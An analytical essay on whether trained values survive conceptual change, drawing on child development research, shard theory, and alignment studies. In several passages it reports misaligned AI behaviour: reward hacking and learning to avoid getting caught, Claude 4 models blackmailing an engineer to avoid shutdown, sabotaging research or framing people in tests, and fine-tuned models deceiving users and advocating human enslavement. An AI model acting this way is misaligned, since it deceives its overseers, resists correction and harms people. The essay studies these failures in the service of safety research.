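If innate drives regenerate concern for others, children with weak drives should care less about others, even when they have normal concepts and ordinary parents. Studies of callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt, come closest to testing this.

Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, used mothers' ratings of 8,958 pairs of twins at 7, 9, 12 and 16. At age seven, the correlation between twins was 0.65 for identical pairs and 0.35 for fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference gives a rough estimate of the genetic share:

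2 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.60

Subtracting this from the identical twins' correlation leaves 0.05 for the shared environment. The remaining 0.35 comes from separate experiences and measurement error.

The researchers then separated each child's starting level from how the traits changed with age. Genes accounted for 76.5% of the differences in starting level and 43.6% of the differences in later change, and mostly different genes influenced the two. This complicates the idea that a fixed set of drives keeps producing the same values. The drives may change as the brain matures, and Chen and Macosko note that events such as puberty alter the strength of innate drives in animals.

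Children's places in the ranking were not especially stable either. The correlation between scores at 7 and 16 was 0.31, or about 0.40 after correction for measurement error. Whatever the drives contribute, children can still change a lot between those ages, from callous to caring or the reverse.

More recent estimates are similar. Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026), in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, put the genetic share at 51% among 1,196 American twins and at 59% or 67% among 13,486 British twins, depending on the statistical model. The British twins came from the same long-running project as those in Takahashi's study and in Knafo and Plomin's, so the British results aren't independent of one another. The British callousness score includes questions about whether the child is considerate and helps people who are hurt, so it partly measures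 a lack of ordinary kindness.

In both of Tomlinson's samples, experiences that twins don't share influenced callousness more in children with higher anxiety. Some researchers think that anxious, callous children become callous in response to adversity such as abuse, which would fit the lasting effects of severe neglect on some of the children from Romanian institutions. Adoption studies that Takahashi and colleagues review found that children whose biological parents were antisocial had a higher risk of callousness even when they were adopted soon after birth, but that warm adoptive parents reduced the risk.

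Treatment results hint at what teaching can do when innate concern is weak. Tomlinson and colleagues report that standard treatments such as parent training help callous children with behaviour problems but don't bring their behaviour into the normal range. In one trial, those with high anxiety improved faster during treatment and then lost their gains sooner. This looks like a value that depends on continued teaching, although the children may have behaved better without caring more.

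### Shard theory

Turner and Pope agree with Byrnes that genes can't specify learned concepts directly, but they give the genome a smaller role. In their shard theory, the genome supplies only simple reward circuitry, and people learn their values from the rewards they get. When a baby tastes juice, the sugar triggers a reward, and she becomes more likely to reach for juice the next time she sees it. Eventually she has what Turner and Pope call a shard, a learned influence on her decisions that becomes active in situations like the ones that produced it. A concern for friends could develop similarly, from many occasions when being with them was rewarding.

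This theory leaves more room for values to persist. Once a child values something, the value affects what she does and therefore which rewards she gets later. Byrnes accepts that people sometimes act to protect their desires, and says he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. Someone who cares about animals might turn down a job in a slaughterhouse for fear that she would stop minding the killing. Such a value could survive a conceptual change without any new reward. But protecting a value deliberately takes foresight, and four-year-olds have little of it.

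Byrnes doubts that shard theory explains why people are not ruthless seekers of power. He also thinks that reward usually keeps shaping people's desires throughout life, and that early experiences rarely fix them for good. When a reader suggested that AI systems might need to be raised like children, whatever their reward function, he answered with evidence from behaviour genetics. He said that identical twins have very similar personalities, and that those raised by different families in the same country are about as similar as those raised together. If values depended mainly on which rewards a child happened to get early on, the family should have a clearer effect. Knafo and Plomin's figure of 3% at age seven supports this point.

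The reply has limits. Byrnes himself says that an identical twin of Nelson Mandela raised among the Yanomami, an indigenous people of the Amazon, would probably have had quite different goals. The twin studies are also compatible with Turner and Pope's view. Genes may affect how rewarding a girl finds it to comfort someone, and a stronger reward would teach her a stronger value. The studies can't show whether that reward still maintains the value years later or only created it.

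Another reader argued that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning. Few people before the eighteenth century felt they should care equally about strangers on the other side of the world, but some now feel this deeply. Byrnes replied that people absorb culture, especially from those they look up to, because their innate drives make them want to. He added that successful moral movements appeal to feelings people already have, such as compassion or a sense of justice. This seems right, but xenophobia also appeals to innate feelings, so the drives alone can't explain why one society keeps slaves and another frees them.

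A better test would study people whose social drives weakened in adulthood, perhaps from an injury to the relevant part of the hypothalamus. If reward maintains their concern for others, that concern should fade gradually, like the value of the toy in the worked example. If their values persist without reward, they should go on caring. Researchers can't run this test until they know which cells to look at.

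### When to stop updating an AI system's values

A designer copying this arrangement would have to decide how long reward should keep changing an AI system's values. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that updating them too much or too little is dangerous.

If the updates continue, the system's desires match its reward function more and more closely, including any mistakes in it. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, a powerful system might discover that it can get approval by kidnapping people's families. AI researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking.

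Stopping the updates early might not help, because the system may learn the wrong value first. Developers might want the system to care about not misleading people, but punish it only when they catch it doing so. Byrnes expects such a system to learn "don't get caught" before it learns "don't mislead", because people's annoyance is a direct result of finding out they were misled.

Stopping also creates problems. The system's final values may depend on accidents such as the order in which it learned things. Byrnes considers this minor compared with the problems that arise when the system's concepts change, including ontological crises. Suppose designers find the concept of human flourishing inside a system, make it strongly desirable and prevent the desire from changing. The system will keep learning, and what it associates with flourishing will shift.

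New situations can also make it unclear how a concept applies. For example, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith may or may not count as helping them. A person would think it over and notice how each possibility felt, which Byrnes describes as consulting their social instincts again and again. An AI system without those instincts might form a preference roughly at random, or dislike every option. It might also replace the confused concept with new ones that have no value attached, and become indifferent to people. In the worked example, these new concepts correspond to a concept that starts at 0 and never receives a reward.

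Byrnes thinks people underestimate this danger because "flourishing" partly means "good". When they ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they check how they feel about it, so the concept seems to extend easily to new cases. A system that had learned only the concept couldn't make that check. Byrnes expects the resulting failures to be blatant, but admits that this is "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it".

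The mechanism humans use to detect other people learns in some situations and not in others, which suggests a compromise. Byrnes doesn't claim that this solves the problem for AI. One reader pointed out that a system could have both problems at once, so there may be no safe amount of updating in between.

### AI systems that lack human drives

An AI system has no hypothalamus, and its developers may give it nothing like compassion or a wish for approval. They may also stop rewarding it when training ends, whereas a child's drives keep working as she grows up. The system could not then regenerate its values from such drives after its ontology changed, even if children can.

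In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes considers whether future AI systems will have something like Approval Reward and gives a different answer for each of three designs.

A system that learns mainly by reinforcement, as he expects the most powerful systems to do, will have Approval Reward only if programmers write it into the reward function. Nobody yet knows how to do that. Even if programmers fully understood how Approval Reward works in people, they would still have to adapt it to a machine that doesn't grow up with a human body in a human society.

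Byrnes doesn't think Approval Reward can fit into a system that resembles the idealised rational agents of decision theory. Such an agent starts with preferences about the world and wants to keep them because they are then more likely to be satisfied. It has no separate wish to be the kind of agent that others would admire.

Large language models are different because they learn by imitating text written by people who have Approval Reward. They often behave as if they had it too. Some researchers see this as a reason for hope, while others think the behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes says he doesn't know who is right, partly because he doesn't expect language models to lead to AI with general human-level abilities.

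One of Byrnes's readers was more optimistic, arguing that models such as Claude Opus can already reason well about unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes agreed that current language models are basically fine and credited this mostly to imitation. But he expects reinforcement learning to increasingly shape their behavior, which would reduce the influence of what they learned from people.

A model could also copy the effects of a drive without acquiring the drive. It might comfort people because comforting words usually follow descriptions of grief in its training text. In familiar situations, this behaviour could be hard to tell from human kindness. But if the model's concepts changed, its kindness would have to persist without an innate response to restore it in the new terms.

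## Whether the human case carries over to trained AI systems

The last premise of the argument from childhood is that whatever carried children's values through conceptual change is present in the training of AI systems, or that designers could put it there. Even if some children's values did persist, the human case could support claims of very different strength:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
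| Values can survive a change of ontology | One clear case in any learning mind |
| Values are likely to survive in learning minds generally | Cases from many different kinds of mind |
| Values are likely to survive in AI systems built as today's are | Signs that these systems share the mechanism that works in humans, or tests on the systems themselves |

Evidence from many children does little to show that values are likely to survive ontology change in learning minds generally, because children have similar brains, drives and teachers. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much this matters. For someone with no prior idea of how often a thing succeeds, the chance of success after n successes in n cases is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a billion children count as a billion cases, the next learning mind is almost certain to keep its values. If humanity counts as one case, the chance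 is 2/3, compared with 1/2 with no cases. The rule also assumes that the next mind is of the same sort as the others, which is in doubt for an AI system.

The human case alone can't show that values are likely to survive in systems like today's. When Turner and Pope made their proposal, one critic called it naive to rely on empathy, because AI systems won't go through the evolution that produced it. Supporters answered that evolution gave humans a learning process, which designers could copy without repeating evolution, just as the Wright brothers built an aeroplane without breeding birds. One added that the principles of bird flight apply to aircraft that can lift a ton, even though no living bird can.

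The comparison with flight is a good answer to anyone who thinks nothing can carry over from humans to AI systems. But engineers had to understand how wings produce lift, and nobody has an equally good account of how human values form. Until someone does, the human case gives designers a reason to look for a mechanism, but very little reason to trust that a particular system's values will survive ontology change.

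### Principles or procedure

Turner and Stuart Armstrong disagree about what designers should learn from the way people handle shifts in ontology. Turner wants to find the principles behind human learning by studying how people acquire values within a lifetime. Armstrong thinks the general procedure people follow when their concepts stop working may be more useful. He doubts the principles would apply elsewhere, because they came from evolution and from human experience in the actual world.

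In Armstrong's analogy, people may grasp numbers under five by instinct, but they invented addition, which works for numbers of any size. Turner doubted that people grasp even these small numbers by instinct, and thought it more likely that their brains and way of learning lead them to pick the numbers up quickly.

Carey's evidence that infants can keep track of three or four objects favours Armstrong on this detail. But on her account, children build counting on that innate ability. If people extend moral concepts in a similar way, a designer who copied only the procedure for extending them would give it nothing to build on.

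In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Armstrong uses "model splintering" to mean the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal, and "concept extrapolation" to mean extending those concepts past the breakdown. Some concepts have one clear successor, as Newtonian energy does in relativity, but others have several. The everyday idea of temperature, for example, led to both a quantity in physics and the science of how warm people feel.

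In one of Armstrong's toy cases, an AI system gets its reward from images of people. The smiling people have the word "happy" written on them and the others have "sad", so the system does not need to distinguish the expression from the word. It then learns to change the text and can write "happy" on a frowning person. A system that followed the procedure would detect that the expression and the word no longer always match, and would list both as candidates for what its reward refers to.

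The four-year-old who is kind to living things faces a similar problem when her concept of a living thing splits into things that act, things that grow and creatures that can suffer. A list of candidate concepts would help, but someone would still have to choose from it. Armstrong acknowledges that it is easy to construct cases with too many options and too much at stake for any procedure to succeed.

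Armstrong told AXRP that no theory guarantees success and none rules it out, so the question mostly has to be settled by experiment. One of his favourite examples of success is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. But we count that as a success because we already think women should vote, which is the problem with identifying true values in hindsight. Armstrong also doubts that the purely human version of the procedure would work all the way up to superintelligence.

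Both approaches address the second half of the premise, that designers could build in what works for people. Turner's draws more on the human case but can't be used until someone finds the principles. Armstrong's could be tried without them, but then the evidence that it works would have to come from machines.

### Physics students and former believers

A 2026 forum discussion addressed how easily people keep their values. It followed an essay that argued against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the view that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal. The essay argued that a goal uses the terms of some ontology and that the ontology changes as intelligence grows, so goals and intelligence can't be independent. For example, an AI system that wanted to make paperclips would have to keep its concept of a paperclip coherent through every revision of its understanding of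 physics.

One reader answered that people keep their values with hardly any effort when their ontology changes. Physics students, for example, don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after an introductory course in quantum mechanics. The reader acknowledged that humans might have something that neural networks lack.

Another participant replied that whether a change of ontology alters a person's goals depends on the change. Gaining or losing belief in an all-powerful, good creator can alter them greatly. A new idea of the self, such as thinking of oneself as a computation instead of a collection of atoms, also seemed more likely to alter goals than learning that solid objects are really interacting forces. On this view, a mind that became much more intelligent would go through many changes of ontology, some of which would shift its goals.

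The reader who had mentioned the students objected that quantum mechanics is a far bigger change than that. On the interpretation the reader had in mind, the universe has a branching tree of histories instead of a single history. If students' goals survive even this, perhaps greater intelligence changes ontology and goals separately, without the change in ontology causing the change in goals.

The students are a weaker example than they seem, because their goals and their taste in art never depended on physics. If Wei Dai is right, they also keep using their everyday model of the world outside the classroom. Whether a value is defined in the terms that changed matters more than the size of the change. A student who cares about her own future and takes the branching histories seriously now has many futures, and her old concern doesn't determine how much she should care about each one.

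Both sides can therefore be right about their own examples. For an AI system, what matters is which of its goals depend on concepts it may revise. A goal of being honest with people probably depends very little on particle physics, but it depends heavily on what counts as a person or a belief.

### Concepts before values

Children care about people and animals years before they have adult concepts of mind and life. Large language models learn in roughly the opposite order. A model acquires adult human concepts in pretraining, by learning to predict human text, and its developers then train it to act on particular values.

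In a 2023 interview with AXRP, Quintin Pope described human learning and the training of language models as basically alike, since both build most of their abilities by predicting what comes next, with some reward to steer them. But people's reward systems operate throughout their lives, whereas developers have usually applied reinforcement learning (training by reward) only after pretraining. Pope said it would be absurd for a biological organism's reward system to switch on only after childhood, and welcomed a method that mixes human preferences into pretraining.

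Pope wants AI systems to form values by the same process as humans because people don't know everything that matters about their own values. Copying the process that produced something is more likely to reproduce features nobody thought to specify. A photograph, for example, copies the look of a painting more precisely than a second painter could, but it lacks the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. By this reasoning, the reversed order of learning is a reason for caution, since the order might matter.

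The reversed order also has an advantage. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, points out that human-like concepts are available to shape an AI system's motives, whereas the animals shaped by natural selection had no concept of genetic fitness and so couldn't come to want it. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company likewise expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default because it learned from human text.

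By the time a model is trained to be kind to living things, it already classifies an oak as alive and the sun as not alive. The rule therefore doesn't have to survive the conceptual change that children begin at around six or seven, which is the change that makes childhood relevant. The problem would arise later, if the model replaced adult human concepts with ones that people lack. Adults who lose their faith or learn quantum mechanics may be a closer comparison than children, although they too adopt ideas that other people already have.

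A model may learn some values along with its concepts, so the order isn't entirely clear-cut. Pope said on AXRP that a person's values include a bias toward thinking of some plans rather than others. Someone who wonders how to get a mother out of a burning building thinks first of firefighters, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. A model could absorb similar biases from human writing, along with worse ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think that Claude models learned from science fiction how an AI might behave, and fell back on this in situations that their safety training didn't cover.

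Earlier learning can also determine what a model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their intended behaviour after pretraining and before alignment fine-tuning, the further training that shapes how a model acts. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on the documents used earlier.

The result is similar to the case of Carey's four-year-old, who would have understood "be gentle with babies" in terms of his own concept of a baby. It also suggests that if a model's concepts changed, repeating the lessons that first taught it a value might teach it a different value.

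### How far and how fast a mind changes

Children's concepts change over years and end up close to those of the adults around them. Armstrong thinks human values seem stable mainly because humans are so limited. He expects that if people could modify themselves freely and become much more intelligent, different parts of them would be stable, and few of their current values would be among those parts.

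Turner responded with a thought experiment in which people could choose pills that would change their values in any way they liked, knowing what each pill would do. Turner asked whether they would really pick one that left them with almost none of their old values. Most people presumably wouldn't. But nobody chooses a conceptual change this way, since a child can't know how a theory will affect her concerns until she has learned it.

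Power may matter as well. One critic of Turner and Pope's proposal argued that people treat one another well partly because they are about equally powerful, and doubted that someone who had always been able to end a conflict by destroying the other side would be kind. Supporters pointed to loving parents, who have far more power than their children, and to people who campaign for animals as counterexamples.

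A supporter also argued that human variation is encouraging. Picking the kindest of about a thousand people amounts to only ten yes-or-no choices (2¹⁰ = 1,024), yet that person is much kinder than average, so the mechanisms behind kindness should have room to go further. This doesn't follow, because the tallest person in a thousand is also much taller than average, and that doesn't show that people could grow to ten metres.

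An AI system's values can also change in ways a child's can't. Developers can retrain it, which may alter its concepts, its values or both within days. A system could reach a new view of the world by its own reasoning during a long task, without further training. It would still have the values it had learned, but it would have to work out how they applied, and it might lack the innate drives that help people do this.

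People who read the system's written reasoning might notice if it went wrong, but that safeguard may be weakening. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### What happens to trained values in current models

Studies of current models mostly test whether trained values extend to new situations or last through more training. Kutasov and colleagues began with the finding that Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of these models' safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the scenarios they acted on their own and used tools such as email.

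Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training, then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Resisting temptations similar to those in the tests (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | about 3% |
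| The same, with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The advice training, without a final rewrite to match the constitution | 19% |

The training in giving advice transferred well. The model had practised only by discussing other people's dilemmas, yet it behaved better when it faced a dilemma of its own and could act. In a broader automated assessment, it also did better than the models trained on temptations similar to those in the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

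If values persist through ontology change, they should extend to new cases without direct teaching. But as far as anyone knows, the model understood blackmail and shutdown the same way before and after this training. It was applying existing concepts to a new situation, so its good behaviour is more like that of a child who is kind at home and then at school than that of a child whose concept of life has changed.

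Other findings suggest that the values were only partly attached to the model. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on documents about the constitution still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Many young children are similar in one respect, since they can say that equal shares are right and still keep more for themselves.

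Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the improvements lasted. They put four versions of a smaller model, three of them trained on documents about the constitution, through reinforcement learning. Those three kept their advantage throughout. But this later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced the values the researchers were tracking, much as parents reinforce a child's kindness by praising it. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

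Later training can undo earlier values. The paper *Emergent Misalignment* describes a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans, in response to prompts unrelated to code. Its picture of the world had presumably changed very little. This seems to be the reverse of the childhood cases, in which concepts change a lot and values apparently change little.

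In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train models out of ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The last result comes from applying the same methods to larger models, not from making one trained model more capable, so it doesn't show that a model's values survive an increase in ability. Anthropic notes that the study didn't test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

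In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier paper, in which Kutasov and colleagues found that the most obvious training had narrow effects and that better results took many attempts. Together, the two accounts suggest that developers can achieve wide transfer but should not expect it by default. If a value often fails to carry over to a new situation described in familiar terms, there is little reason to assume it would survive a change in the terms themselves.

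### What a test of ontology change would need

None of these studies tests whether a model's values survive a change of ontology, but informed people have opinions about what would happen. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, imagines choosing between what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would want after ideal reflection, including better knowledge. Hubinger calls it "a pretty close call" and would probably pick Claude, but remains very worried about future systems. *Returning to ARC* describes the tools for controlling how models generalise as very crude, and gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

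Comparing successive models wouldn't show whether a model's values survive a change in its concepts. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) uses 300,000 real conversations to compare the values that different Claude models express. It places them on four scales, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour. Each model had somewhat different character training, so the comparison resembles a cross-sectional study of children from different families. The scales might be more informative if researchers applied them to a single model before and after its concepts changed.

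Researchers could bring about such a change by training a small model from scratch on writing about an invented world, in which one concept covers two things that later turn out to be different. They would teach the model to protect whatever falls under the concept. Then they would train one copy of it on documents that split the concept but contain nothing about what deserves protection, and a second copy on documents that add facts but leave the concept whole. If only the first copy changed what it protected, the split would be the likely cause.

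In some ways, this experiment would be easier than a study of children. Researchers could save a copy of the model at every step and look for a brief dip in the value. They could rerun the change from the same starting point, and they could prevent anyone from reteaching the value along the way, which no ethical study of children could do. But they would have to understand both the old and new concepts to write the documents and judge the results, so the experiment could show whether a model's values survive a change to concepts that people already have, as a child's must, but not whether they would survive a change to concepts that people don't have.
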